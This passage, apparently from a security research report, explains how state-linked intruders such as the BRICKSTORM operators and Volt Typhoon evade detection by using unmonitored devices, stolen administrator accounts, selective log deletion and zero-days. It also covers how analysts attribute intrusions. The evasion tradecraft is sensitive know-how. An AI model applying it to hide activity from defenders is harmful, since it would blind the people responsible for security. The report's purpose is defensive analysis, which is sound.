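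Microsoft could have caught the forgeries itself. Google relies as far as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them, so it can recognise any it did not issue. Microsoft's system accepted any token with a valid signature. The Board considered the intrusion preventable and called the company's security culture inadequate.

### What changed afterwards

After lawmakers criticised Microsoft for charging extra for security logs, the company agreed in July 2023 to offer the enhanced logging for free, CIO Dive reported. The charge had left the Commerce Department without records. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted all cloud companies to go further and keep logs of access to customers' data for at least six months by default. It also recommended logging every access to a signing key and keeping those records while the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.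 If Microsoft had done this, it might have been able to tell when the thieves took the key.

Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, wrote after the review that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). But in January 2024 the company had disclosed that a different group, which the US government has linked to Russian intelligence, had got into its corporate email. It later turned out that the group had also accessed some of Microsoft's source code.

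After SolarWinds, Mandia asked Congress for a confidential system in which a small group of agencies and companies could share signs of an attack immediately. He argued that fear of lawsuits and bad publicity kept victims silent while other organisations remained exposed. Such a system would spread news of an intrusion faster, but someone would still have to detect it first. Free logs do not guarantee detection either. The Board heard that smaller organisations would find it difficult to analyse MailItemsAccessed logs as deeply as the State Department did.

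## Why are the most capable intruders so hard to see?

Capable intruders are hard to see mainly because they work from devices that cannot run EDR, use real accounts and the victim's own tools, destroy logs, and get in through flaws that nobody else knows about yet. The intruders in the espionage campaign built around the hidden access program BRICKSTORM did all four.

Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, described the campaign from cases Mandiant had worked on since March 2025. The victims were US organizations, most notably law firms, technology companies, online software providers and firms that run business processes for others. The intruders seem to have wanted material on national security and trade from the law firms. Software providers offered a way to reach their customers' data, and technology companies had source code that an attacker could search for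 new flaws. The intruders stayed undetected for an average of 393 days.

Mandiant attributes the campaign to UNC5221 and closely related clusters, which it suspects are linked to China. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), from US and Canadian agencies, more firmly attributes use of the program to Chinese state-sponsored attackers. More than one team may have the program. MITRE's *BRICKSTORM* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists five names for its users, though some of these overlap.

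### Devices that nobody watches

Storage appliances and the systems that run virtual machines, like edge devices, usually cannot run EDR. Security teams often leave this equipment out of central logging, and some companies have no complete list of what they own. The intruders who used the BRICKSTORM malware established themselves on these devices and reached ordinary computers from there. They named the malware's files to resemble the device's own software.

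Their favourite target was VMware vCenter, which manages a company's virtual machines (computers simulated in software). In at least two cases they used it to copy virtual machines that held passwords. The originals probably had security software, but the intruders never switched the copies on, so the software in them never ran. One copy existed for less than half an hour. vCenter logged the copying, but a team that relied on EDR alerts would have missed it.

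Sometimes the compromised device belongs to another company. In September 2025, the security firm Volexity found BRICKSTORM malware that had been on a victim's storage appliance for about 18 months (The Hacker News, 2026). The intruders had infected the firewall of the contractor that managed the victim's IT, and had apparently come in through that contractor. The victim could not have monitored that firewall even if it had monitored all of its own equipment.

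### Real accounts and ordinary tools

Intruders with an administrator's password need little malware. The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, although China disputes this. According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory with the NSA, the FBI and other agencies, the group broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The US agencies had high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. They saw signs that it had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

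After breaking into a network, Volt Typhoon mostly logs in as an administrator and uses commands that come with Windows. Real administrators do the same all day, so each action looks normal. The group has also studied its victims' habits by extracting records of successful logins, which show when people normally work. In some cases, it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. At one water utility, the intruders moved between servers over nine months.

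Intruders can keep access to a network for five years without being continuously present. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) reported that the group often enters a network for only a few hours or minutes and then erases its tracks. It connects through a chain of hijacked home routers and similar devices, which it uses for one entry and then discards, so a defender gains little by blocking the last address in the chain. Between visits, the group may leave nothing running in the victim's network for defenders to find, but it can return for as long as its stolen passwords work. In one network, it probably copied password databases from three servers over four years, which would have kept its stolen passwords current.

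Not all of this requires great skill. According to the advisory, Volt Typhoon often uses publicly available code to exploit known flaws. One victim had left its firewall unpatched, and some victims were small organisations with limited security. Zetter pointed out that officials had called the group highly sophisticated for years while giving little evidence. The one-use chains are better evidence of skill than the five years of access, which may also reflect poorly defended networks.

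### Flaws that nobody has described

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the manufacturer has a fix. Defenders have no patch to install and no description of the attack to search for. Mandiant confirmed that intruders got in through a zero-day in at least one BRICKSTORM case. In the others, it found signs that the intruders had worked from edge devices early on, but no proof of how they had taken over those devices.

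Such flaws can stay secret for a long time. The Hacker News reported that a suspected Chinese cluster had exploited one in a Dell backup product since mid-2024, and that Google made this public only in February 2026. *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network* (Kovacs, October 2026) describes a flaw in Cisco equipment used to link a company's offices. Researchers connected its exploitation to infrastructure that overlapped with Volt Typhoon's.

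Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers first exploited a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch was released. A few very early exploits could produce that average, and attackers still exploit many flaws only after the patch is out. Even a prompt patch does not remove intruders who are already inside, so when a manufacturer discloses a zero-day, its customers have to search their old logs, if they still have them, for signs of earlier attacks.

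Using an unknown flaw hides only the initial break-in. The intruders must then find accounts, reach other machines and move data, and any of these steps can reveal them.

### What remains after 393 days

Volt Typhoon deletes log entries selectively, which is harder to notice than an empty log. The BRICKSTORM intruders also removed their traces, in one case by creating a vCenter account, using it to install BRICKSTORM and deleting the account, all within 13 minutes. In several cases they later removed BRICKSTORM too, and investigators found it only in old backups.

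Companies delete most records on a schedule, so evidence disappears even if the intruders erase nothing. Mandiant calls 90 days of logs standard. A victim that keeps that much and discovers the intrusion on day 393 has records only from day 303 onwards. The missing 303 days are 77% of the intrusion and include the initial entry. If the intruders were equally likely to steal a given file on any day, there is a 77% chance that the record of the theft is gone.

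Keeping logs for longer helps, but a year is not enough for the longest stays.

| Length of stay | Days missing with 90-day logs | With one-year logs | With two-year logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 393 days (BRICKSTORM average) | 303 | 28 | 0 |
| 510 days (a victim that CISA helped) | 420 | 145 | 0 |
| Five years (Volt Typhoon, some networks) | 1,736 | 1,461 | 1,096 |

If an intrusion began before the oldest surviving logs, investigators can sometimes still date it from other traces. Windows servers, for example, keep a separate record of network logins that often goes back much further than the ordinary logs, and an old backup may contain the malware. These traces can show that an intruder was present in a certain month, but they rarely show everything the intruder did.

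The 510-day case shows how much about an intrusion can stay unknown. On 11 April 2024 the intruders entered a web server through a hidden access tool already on it. The incident data did not show who had put the tool there, when, or how. The intruders copied a database of accounts the same day and reached the internal network the next day. They also exported cryptographic keys. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, so 510 days is a minimum.

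### Ten events in ten million

Even with complete logs, the defender would face a base-rate problem. When malicious events are very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's systems record 10 million events a day, 10 of them malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. Each day it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and about 10 correct ones.

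- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,000 is real. Checking all of the roughly 10,000 daily alerts at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours a day, the work of more than 200 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in a million. Catching more of the malicious events would hardly help, because a detector that caught all of them would add just one true alert every ten days.

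Defenders can accept missing many malicious events if doing so reduces false alarms, because one good alert may expose a whole intrusion. Suppose one intruder causes all 10 of a day's malicious events, which are mixed in with about 10 million innocent ones. A stricter detector that catches only 20% of malicious events and wrongly flags one innocent event in a million would raise about 12 alerts that day, 2 of them real. It would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one of the intruder's events.

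That calculation assumes that each event has an independent chance of being caught. An intruder who always acts like an administrator may get past the same rule ten times in a row, and a rule strict enough to flag that intruder will also flag real administrators.

### What defenders can do

Mandiant recommends sending logs to a central store immediately, so that an intruder who wipes a device cannot destroy the only copy. The store should raise an alert if a device stops reporting, and keep the administrative logs of network devices for at least a year. A year of logs can fit on a single hard disk, since 10 million one-kilobyte records a day add up to about 3.7 terabytes, but keeping them quickly searchable costs more. The case for central storage is based mainly on the risk that intruders will wipe local logs and on investigations that failed for lack of logs, rather than on any measured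 effect on detection.

The evidence for threat hunting is more direct. Yoder and colleagues knew of multiple customers who found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups for patterns typical of its code. Searching for exact file fingerprints or known internet domains would probably have failed, because Mandiant never saw the intruders reuse a malware sample or a control domain. But nobody knows how many other hunts missed an intruder.

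Monitoring edge devices can work even without EDR, because their normal behaviour is so limited. A firewall's management interface should contact the internet for little more than fetching updates and sending crash reports to the manufacturer. BRICKSTORM sometimes communicated through popular cloud services, which would look ordinary coming from a laptop but suspicious coming from a firewall. The base-rate problem is much smaller for edge devices because they produce so little innocent traffic.

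Decoys also make these intruders easier to detect. A defender might leave a fake password in a file or create an account that no employee uses, so that almost any attempt to log in with it is worth investigating. The BRICKSTORM intruders took passwords from a vault and a script, which are both natural places for a decoy. But an intruder who studies login records, as Volt Typhoon does, might notice that nobody uses the decoy account.

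Network operators can also see connections that the victims overlook. Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the telecoms company Lumen, tracked Volt Typhoon's chains of hijacked devices for three years. Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026) reports that this tracking helped the company alert hundreds of affected customers. This is strong evidence that outside monitoring finds intrusions and that hundreds of organisations had not dealt with the problem themselves.

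Discovering intruders does not guarantee that they will be removed. In the Volexity case, the intruders used stolen firewall credentials to return after the first clean-up. In one of Mandiant's cases, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months away. A quiet network in the weeks after a clean-up is therefore weak evidence that the intruders have gone.

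### No evidence of theft

A company that has found an intruder often announces that it has "no evidence" that data was stolen. This is reassuring only if the company's records would have shown a theft.

Suppose investigators initially put the chance that the intruders stole something at 50%. If they search complete records that would reveal a theft 95% of the time and find nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. Now suppose they have logs for only 90 of the 393 days and would recognise 80% of thefts in that period. If a theft was equally likely on any day, they had only an 18% chance of finding it, so when they find nothing, the chance that one occurred falls only to 45%. The company can truthfully announce in both cases that it found no evidence of theft, but it has good evidence that nothing was stolen only in the first case.

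A company can, in principle, find positive evidence that no data was stolen. If traffic records for the whole intrusion show that a server sent out one gigabyte in total, nobody removed a 50-gigabyte archive from it over the network. But the records must cover every route out, and the intruders must not have controlled the device that made them. The company also needs to know what was sent, because some of the BRICKSTORM intruders downloaded source code through the normal web page with real accounts. Mandiant warns that a company that cannot rule out a theft may have to assume one happened and disclose it.

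The US agencies' early findings about Volt Typhoon show the same difficulty. In a 2024 advisory, the agencies agreed with industry reports that the group explored networks but did not take data out. Yet they also described the theft of password databases and, in one case, the probable theft of files that included diagrams of industrial control equipment. By October 2026, Mike Horka of Black Lotus Labs had told Zetter that his team had seen the group take documents on military operations, and that he thought the group was combining espionage with preparation for a conflict. The group may have changed its methods after 2024, or investigators may have missed earlier thefts.

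## What technical evidence links an intrusion to a known group?

Investigators link an intrusion to a known group by comparing its traces with those of earlier intrusions. A match is stronger evidence if few attackers leave that trace, and if it is hard to change or copy. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), which blamed the Chinese army's Unit 61398 for a series of intrusions, explains that the presence of HTRAN, a program that forwards traffic, does not alone help to identify a group, because anyone can download it. The report treats a custom backdoor (a hidden access program) that nobody has seen elsewhere as much stronger evidence, though generally not enough by itself.

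| Evidence | Where investigators find it | What it can show | How easily it changes or spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses and domains | Network logs, malware, domain registers | Which servers the attackers used, and who else contacted them | Quick to replace; several groups may share a server |
| Malware code | Samples from victims' computers | A common author, or access to the same source code | Slow to rewrite, but groups share, buy and steal it |
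| Language traces | Messages inside malware, keyboard settings | Languages that the authors or operators use | Settings change in seconds, habitual errors less easily |
| Working hours | Times of logins, commands and malware builds | Likely time zones, weekends and holidays | Operators can work shifts or reset clocks |
| Operators' mistakes | Reused nicknames, email accounts, phone numbers | Sometimes a real person | Hard to undo once public, but careful operators make few |
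| Choice of victims | Records of many intrusions | Whose interests the thefts serve | Slow to change, but rivals may want the same data |
| TTPs | Commands and logs, pieced together | Habits and training | Slow to change, but often common to many groups |

Malware usually contains a domain name rather than a fixed address, so that the attackers can point it to a new server if they lose the old one. Analysts look up which addresses the domain has pointed to, and which other domains have pointed to the same addresses. Even false registration details can help. Someone who registered domains for APT1 repeatedly gave their home town as "Yellow Spring", Ohio (the town is called Yellow Springs), and once added a phone number with China's country code.

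To compare malware, analysts turn each sample back into readable instructions and look for the same functions in older samples. They ignore code from public libraries because unrelated programs use it too. Other shared code may come from a common author or a common supplier. Messages that programmers leave in their code are another clue. APT1's tools contained phrases such as "File no exist" and "Exception Catched", which suggest that the programmers were not native English speakers but don't identify their first language.

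An intruder's working hours narrow down the possible locations only a little. Commands sent between 01:00 and 10:00 GMT from Monday to Friday fit a nine-to-six working day in China, but also in Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. A gap on a national holiday would be more specific evidence. If intruders adapt to the victim's office hours, as Volt Typhoon may have done, the timing of their activity reflects only the victim's schedule.

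The choice of victims can mislead because each security company sees mainly its own customers. Of the 141 victims that Mandiant linked to APT1, 115 were in the United States, where Mandiant is based. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) caution in *From IOCs to Group Profiles* that many groups use the same tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs).

### Addresses on shared relay networks

Attackers rarely connect to a victim directly. APT1 went through "hop points", mostly computers it had taken over from uninvolved owners and sometimes used for years. If only one group uses a hop point, its address still links that group's intrusions, wherever the computer is.

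A relay network of hijacked routers weakens the link between an IP address and a group. The network's operator can let several groups send traffic through the same devices, and may not belong to any of them. Two companies that log the same address may therefore have had different intruders. One intruder can also appear under many addresses, because the devices through which traffic leaves the network change. Volt Typhoon used each chain of devices for a single entry.

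Suppose 21 groups are equally likely to be behind an intrusion. If the victim's log contains an address that only one of them uses, that address identifies the group responsible. If the address belongs to a network that six of the groups use equally often, each of the six has a one-in-six chance of being responsible. Analysts who do not know that the groups share the network may do worse and merge all six into one cluster. Analysts can still try to identify the network's operator or look for the connections that enter the network at the other end, but the victim's logs do not contain those connections.

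### Building a cluster before naming anyone

Many analysts organise this work with the Diamond Model, which Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz developed at the US Department of Defense. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (2013) describes each step of an intrusion as an event with four corners: an adversary uses a capability, such as malware, over some infrastructure against a victim. Analysts attach a confidence value to each corner. They expect most corners to be empty at first and use the gaps to decide what to look for.

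In the engine company's case, one event is the transfer of the drawings on day 64. The victim is the company, the infrastructure is the rented server, and the capability includes the engineer's stolen password. The fourth corner, the adversary, is unknown. Analysts "pivot", which means using one known corner to find others. They search other networks for traffic to the rented server and find it at a shipyard. There they discover a custom program, search for it elsewhere, and find it at a naval research institute, where the program connects to a second server.

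Analysts arrange the events at each victim in order, as an activity thread. Threads with enough in common form an activity group, also called an activity cluster. A single pivot through a shared server or tool may mistakenly add another attacker's intrusion to the cluster.

Companies set different thresholds for naming a cluster. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, requires its analysts to fill at least two corners of the Diamond Model before they create a temporary group. Unit 42 builds on the same model but also scores each piece of evidence for reliability and credibility.

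Mandiant's UNC clusters begin with traces that have direct forensic links to one another. *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) explains that these clusters can grow, merge or "graduate" to a named group. Before a cluster graduates, analysts must understand how the attackers operate in every phase of an intrusion and link them to a state-aligned programme or a criminal operation. In 2019 there were 50 named groups and thousands of unnamed clusters.

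Shortly after the SolarWinds intrusion was discovered, Mandiant published details about the intruders under the label UNC2452 so that other companies could act on the findings. It merged the cluster into APT29, a group linked to Russian intelligence, only many months later, according to *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023). Collier and Ronis also separate confidence from specificity, since an analyst may be highly confident that a Russian state body sponsored an operation but much less sure which Russian group carried it out. Google, Mandiant's parent company, has labels for such intermediate cases. In Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution*, "Mandiant Suspected" means high or moderate confidence that a cluster belongs to a known group, and "Possible Association" means low confidence.

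With thousands of clusters, analysts can easily overlook a match, so Berninger's team wrote a program to suggest candidates. It gives each trait a score:

score = (the trait's share of the cluster's records) × ln(all clusters ÷ clusters with the trait)

If 5 of 1,000 clusters use a certain malware family, the logarithm is ln(1,000/5) ≈ 5.3. For a family used by 900, it is ln(1,000/900) ≈ 0.11. When the two families make up equal shares of a cluster, the rare one counts about 50 times as much. The program then compares two clusters by their pattern of scores rather than their size, so a small new cluster can closely resemble a large, old group.

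The team also had to decide how much weight to give malware compared with, say, the location of servers. It drew thousands of artificial clusters from the records of known groups and found the weights with which the program best recognised which pairs came from the same group. This tests only whether the program's results match the analysts' earlier decisions. If analysts had wrongly combined two attackers, the program would learn to do the same. Within months of its introduction in December 2018, the program had helped analysts find or justify dozens of mergers.

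### Why one group has many names

Each security company builds clusters from its own telemetry, which it seldom shares, and gives them its own names. The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists Comment Crew, Comment Panda, TG-8223 and Byzantine Candor as other organisations' names for APT1.

Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025), in *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, collected 3,287 names for attacker groups from public sources and used published lists of synonyms to sort them into 977 sets. About 62% of the sets contained only one name, while 2% had 15 or more. Groups that more companies had reported on tended to have more names (a correlation of 0.88), as one would expect if each company adds its own.

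Temporary names add to the total, because a company must keep the old label so that readers can find its earlier reports. Some names also refer to a tool or an operation. Analysts first attributed all intrusions that used Winnti, a remote access program, to a "Winnti Group", and later discovered that several groups had the program.

Lists of synonyms for group names can help readers but also mislead them, because two companies' clusters may only partly overlap, as MITRE notes in its own catalogue of groups. One list treats Dark Seoul, an operation usually linked to North Korea's Lazarus Group, as a synonym for Bronze Edison, the security company Secureworks's name for a different attacker. If one follows every synonym, this single doubtful entry connects 114 names linked to Lazarus with 400 others, many of them for Chinese groups. Removing it reduces the number of supposed pairs of synonyms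 from 131,841 to 86,241.

Companies have tried to reduce the confusion over group names. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that it and Microsoft would match their names for the same attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) replaces numbered names with two-word names that indicate a group's origin. APT29 is now ICE RELIC, where RELIC stands for Russia. Google kept UNC for new clusters. It acknowledged that exact matches between companies' names are rarely possible, because no two organisations see the same activity. A common naming standard would not solve this unless companies also shared the evidence behind the names.

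### APT1: from Shanghai addresses to an army unit

Mandiant began by grouping intrusions at 141 organisations over seven years. The intrusions shared servers and tools, including two programs for stealing email, GETMAIL and MAPIGET, that Mandiant had not seen any other group use.

Between January 2011 and January 2013, it also observed 1,905 logins to the hop points through Remote Desktop, a program for controlling a computer from afar. The logins came from 832 addresses, 788 of which were in four blocks belonging to a Shanghai internet provider. In 97% of the logins, the operator's computer sent a keyboard setting for simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Remote Desktop sends this setting automatically, so the operators may not have known they were revealing it.

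The operators also used HTRAN to forward traffic from victims, and had to enter the destination address themselves. Of the 614 addresses they entered, 613 were in the same four blocks. These addresses are better evidence than the apparent source of an attack, because the forwarding would have failed if they had been wrong. Faking this evidence would have required someone to impersonate Shanghai operators consistently for years, on computers where the victims were unlikely to look.

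But the four blocks contain 524,288 addresses, so they can narrow the location to a city but not to a building. The public register listed a contact on Pudong Avenue for two of the blocks, and Mandiant inferred that those two served Pudong, the district where Unit 61398 has its headquarters. The contact worked for the provider, so the street address is weak evidence of where the provider's customers were.

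Mistakes by individual operators also helped the investigators. In January 2004, someone with the nickname UglyGorilla asked on a Chinese military website whether China had "cyber troops". The email address for that account was used to register the first known APT1 domain that October. The nickname appeared in APT1 malware in 2007. In 2011, hackers leaked the user accounts of rootkit.com, a security research site, which showed that UglyGorilla had registered there with the same email address, from an IP address in one of the four Shanghai blocks. On another site, a user with the same nickname gave the name Wang Dong. Other operators logged in to Facebook from their attack servers, probably because China's censorship blocked direct access.

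A second persona, DOTA, often used the password "2j3c1k". Mandiant interpreted this as Chinese abbreviations for 2nd Bureau, 3rd Division, 1st Section. That fits Unit 61398, which is the 2nd Bureau of its department, but the interpretation is still a guess.

Finally, Mandiant gathered public information about the unit. It recruited people with computer skills and good English, and had a 12-storey building in Pudong from 2007. In an internal memo, the state-owned China Telecom agreed to give the unit access to cable ducts for national defence. All of this matched a large group that stole mostly from English-speaking organisations.

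Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as investigators move from technical questions to political ones, and it does here. The evidence that one group was working from Shanghai is very strong. The evidence that the group was the unit itself is weaker, despite the large number of logins, because Mandiant did not trace any login to the unit's building and had to rely on the match between the group's profile and the unit's.

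### WannaCry: from shared code to Lazarus

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 300,000 computers and disrupted hospitals, banks and schools. Researchers began with the code because there was no long espionage campaign to study. Within days, Neel Mehta of Google pointed out that a WannaCry sample from February shared code with a 2015 sample of Contopee, a backdoor that the security company Symantec had already attributed to Lazarus. Suiche examined the match further in *WannaCry*, and the security company Kaspersky also came to suspect a link to Lazarus.

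The shared code set up encrypted connections. To open one, a program offers a list of ciphers, or encryption methods, and both samples drew theirs from the same 75. Help Net Security's *More links between WannaCry and Lazarus group revealed* noted that OpenSSL, a widely used public library, has more than 300. There are about 10⁷² ways to pick 75 items from 300, so two programmers are very unlikely to have arrived at the same set independently. According to SC Media, Symantec had seen this sequence of ciphers only in Lazarus tools and WannaCry. Copying or a common source could still explain the match.

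The matching code was in the February sample but not in the version that spread in May, so Motherboard's *Snippet of WannaCry Ransomware Linked to Suspected North Korean Malware* called the match only a lead. Symantec needed to show both that Lazarus was behind the early version and that the same people had released the later one.

Lifehacker Australia's *Symantec Suspects WannaCry Comes From North Korea* summarised the links, beyond the cipher list, that Symantec found between the early version of WannaCry and Lazarus. The attackers had spread WannaCry in March and April with a modified version of a known Lazarus backdoor. Another program from the attacks used the same control addresses as two Lazarus tools and hid its code the same way WannaCry did. The control addresses are especially useful evidence because they do not come from the shared code.

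Symantec argued that the early version had spread very little and used only a few Bitcoin wallets, so criminal groups had probably not shared it. IBTimes UK's *Symantec cyber sleuths* quotes the company's conclusion that a single group had operated both versions. The argument is plausible but weaker than the code match, because another group could still have had a copy.

Ten days after the WannaCry outbreak, Symantec called it "highly likely" that a group affiliated with North Korea was responsible (Fortune, *Experts Say It's 'Highly Likely' North Korea Was Behind the WannaCry Ransomware*, 2017). FireEye was more cautious. Its analyst Ben Read said that WannaCry's operators, at a minimum, probably shared software development resources with North Korean spies (The Washington Times, 2017). The code evidence directly supports this narrower claim, while Symantec's claim also relies on the other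 links.

Neither company had shown that the North Korean government ordered the attack. CyberScoop described two theories: a member of Lazarus might have acted alone for money, or the attack might have been an approved operation to fund further hacking. Symantec could not verify either theory, and the attack would leave the same code behind in both cases.

### Adding up the clues

Bayes' rule shows how much a set of clues should change an analyst's mind. The analyst starts with the prior odds, which are the chance that the suspected group carried out the intrusion divided by the chance that it didn't, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each clue. That ratio is how often the clue appears if the group did it, divided by how often it appears if somebody else did.

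Suppose the odds that a certain group was behind an intrusion start at 1 to 20, or about 5%. Investigators then find a private tool that the group uses in 60% of its intrusions and that appears in 2% of comparable intrusions by others. They also find that the intruders' working hours are three times as likely if the group is responsible as if it is not.

- Private tool: 0.6 ÷ 0.02 = 30, so the odds become 1/20 × 30 = 1.5 to 1, or 60%
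- Working hours: 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to 1, or 82%

The 2% is the hardest number to know, because it depends on intrusions by attackers whom the analyst may never have seen. If others have quietly obtained the tool and use it in 10% of their intrusions, the tool's ratio falls from 30 to 6. The same evidence from the victim then gives final odds of 0.9 to 1, or 47%.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the clues are independent once we know whether the group did it. Suppose the investigators inferred the working hours from the private tool's build times. If another group had obtained a finished copy, those times would still reflect the original developer's day. The hours then add no evidence beyond the tool itself, so their ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 60%.

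The error grows quickly with stronger clues. If the investigators find a second private tool, also with a ratio of 30, and treat it as independent of the first, the odds rise from 1.5:1 to 45:1, a probability of 98%. But if the same developer always supplies the two tools together, anyone who has one also has the other, and the probability is still 60%. The second ratio must therefore be calculated only from intrusions in which the first tool appears, by comparing how often the second appears when the suspected group is responsible with how often it appears when someone else is.

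Several matching functions in two pieces of malware may all have been copied together, so they count as little more than one clue. Shared control servers add more evidence, unless one supplier provided both the code and the servers. If an attacker plants several clues to implicate someone else, those clues are not independent either, because they all result from the same decision.

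## How reliable is technical attribution when it is tested?

Technical attribution works fairly well for attackers that analysts have studied before and much worse for others. Even the good results need caution, because in most tests an answer counts as correct if it matches a security company's earlier conclusion, which may have been wrong.

### How distinctive are known groups?

Saha and colleagues examined how many groups use techniques or software that no other known group uses. They used two public catalogues: MITRE ATT&CK, which lists the techniques and software of 152 groups, and Malpedia, which links 800 groups to malware. Only 34% of the ATT&CK groups had a unique technique, while 73% had at least one unique program. In Malpedia, only 24% of groups had a unique program.

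Groups look less distinctive in a larger catalogue because each added group may use a program that had seemed unique to another. Suppose one group uses a certain program and every other group has a 0.5% chance of using it too. The chance that the program is unique to the first group is 47% if there are 151 other groups (0.995¹⁵¹), but only 2% if there are 799. Even Malpedia omits groups that nobody has discovered, so some of the programs it links to only one group are probably used by others.

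Gaps in the records also lower the figures. Saha and colleagues merged the two catalogues and added the flaws that groups had exploited, along with further techniques from published reports. Even then, 64% of groups had nothing unique. But only 418 of the 807 groups had any recorded behaviour, so the rest could not have anything unique. Roughly 70% of the groups with some record did. The 64% is therefore better evidence of thin public records than of attackers all behaving alike.

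A combination of behaviours can identify a group even if each one is common. If 20% of groups use each of four techniques, and groups choose them independently, only about one group in 600 will use all four. In practice, the choices are not independent, because some techniques only make sense together. Saha and colleagues found little similarity between most groups' profiles, which suggests that combinations can distinguish groups, although profiles with many gaps would also look dissimilar. A single intrusion reveals only some of a group's habits, and these may not be the ones recorded in its profile.

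### Ransomware attacks under one name

Real incidents are a harder test of such combinations. In *High Stakes, Low Certainty* (2025), van der Horst, Kho and colleagues interviewed 20 specialists and compared the techniques in 27 ransomware reports from a European security company. Victims who consider paying a ransom need to know who attacked them, because paying a sanctioned group can be a crime.

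The researchers measured overlap as the number of techniques that two lists share, divided by the length of the shorter list. Reports on the same group overlapped by 0.37 on average, compared with 0.21 between different groups. The reports did not form clear clusters by group. The sample was small, with only five groups appearing in more than one report. The two averages are also not quite comparable, because the researchers combined each group's reports before comparing different groups.

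Some of the variation arises because organizations record different techniques for the same group. For BlackCat, the company had listed 43 techniques and CISA had listed 10, but only two were on both lists. The rest of the variation may reflect real differences between attacks, since many ransomware gangs rent their software to affiliates, who break into victims' networks in their own ways. Two attacks under one gang's name may therefore be the work of different people. Gangs also change their names after governments sanction them.

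One interviewee called TTPs "too generic to really make a high-confidence distinction between groups", which is a problem for the common advice to rely on them because they change slowly. In ransomware cases, investigators instead start with the ransom note, check that the contact channel belongs to the gang it names, and then compare internet addresses with earlier cases. This works because a gang that wants to be paid has a reputation to protect and usually gives its real name, but espionage cases have no ransom note to start from.

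*A Machine Learning based Empirical Evaluation of Cyber Threat Actors* (2023), an earlier test, reported 95% accuracy for models trained on behaviour and 40% for models trained on traces such as addresses and file fingerprints. But the existing behaviour data had only one example per group, so the researchers built a new version to train their models. A model can do well on such data and still fail to handle the variation between real attacks by one group.

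Published confidence levels may be unreliable too. An interviewee told van der Horst and colleagues that companies sometimes mark a finding as high confidence because they fear a lower rating would discredit their research. Twelve of the 20 interviewees warned that a wrong attribution could have severe legal or financial consequences, and participants said the law was unclear about how certain a victim must be before paying.

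### When the culprit is not on the list

Most programs that attribute malware choose from a fixed list of groups. If such a program is right 90% of the time for groups on its list, but half of the malware it receives comes from other groups, it will be right only 45% of the time. Tests seldom reveal this drop in accuracy, because researchers usually take all their test samples from the listed groups. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (Williams, Sobey and Karafili, 2026) lists 17 earlier approaches, only one of which had been tested on unlisted groups.

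Williams and colleagues trained a conventional program on malware from 12 groups, then removed one group at a time from the training data but kept its samples in the test. They also built a program that has separate detectors for each group and leaves a sample unattributed if none of them finds enough evidence. The table gives each program's precision, averaged over the groups. Precision is the share of samples assigned to a group that really belong to it.

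| Test | Must name a group | May decline |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 groups in training | 91% | 98% |
| One group missing, average of 12 tests | 78% | 96% |
| Gorgon Group missing | 54% | 76% |

When all the groups were known, the program that could decline to attribute a sample made 87% fewer mistakes than the conventional program, but it gave 14% fewer correct answers. Gorgon Group was the hardest case for both programs. MITRE describes it as probably based in Pakistan, yet the conventional program assigned many of its samples to APT28 or APT29, which are both linked to Russia. The program that could decline did so for only 53% of Gorgon Group's samples and assigned many of the rest to APT28.

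In a harder test, Williams and colleagues trained the second program on 12 of 72 groups, and 87% of the test samples came from the other 60. The program declined to attribute 94% of the samples from unknown groups, and the researchers report a precision of 92%. This average apparently treats "unknown" as one more group, so it rises whenever the program correctly declines. An investigator would rather know how often the program is right when it does name a group, which one can estimate from the published counts:

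- Correctly named: 69% of 904 samples from known groups ≈ 624
- Wrongly named, from known groups: 1% of 904 ≈ 9
- Wrongly named, from unknown groups: 6% of 5,615 ≈ 337

When the program named a group, it was right only about 64% of the time (624 of 970 samples). The cause is the same base-rate problem that produces false alarms in detection. Being able to decline to name a group still helped a great deal, because a program that had to name one of the 12 groups every time could have been right for at most 14% of all samples.

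### WhisperGate: the right agency, the wrong unit

In January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers used destructive malware called WhisperGate against Ukrainian government agencies. They posed as Polish hackers in messages on defaced websites. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) traces how the attribution changed over the following years.

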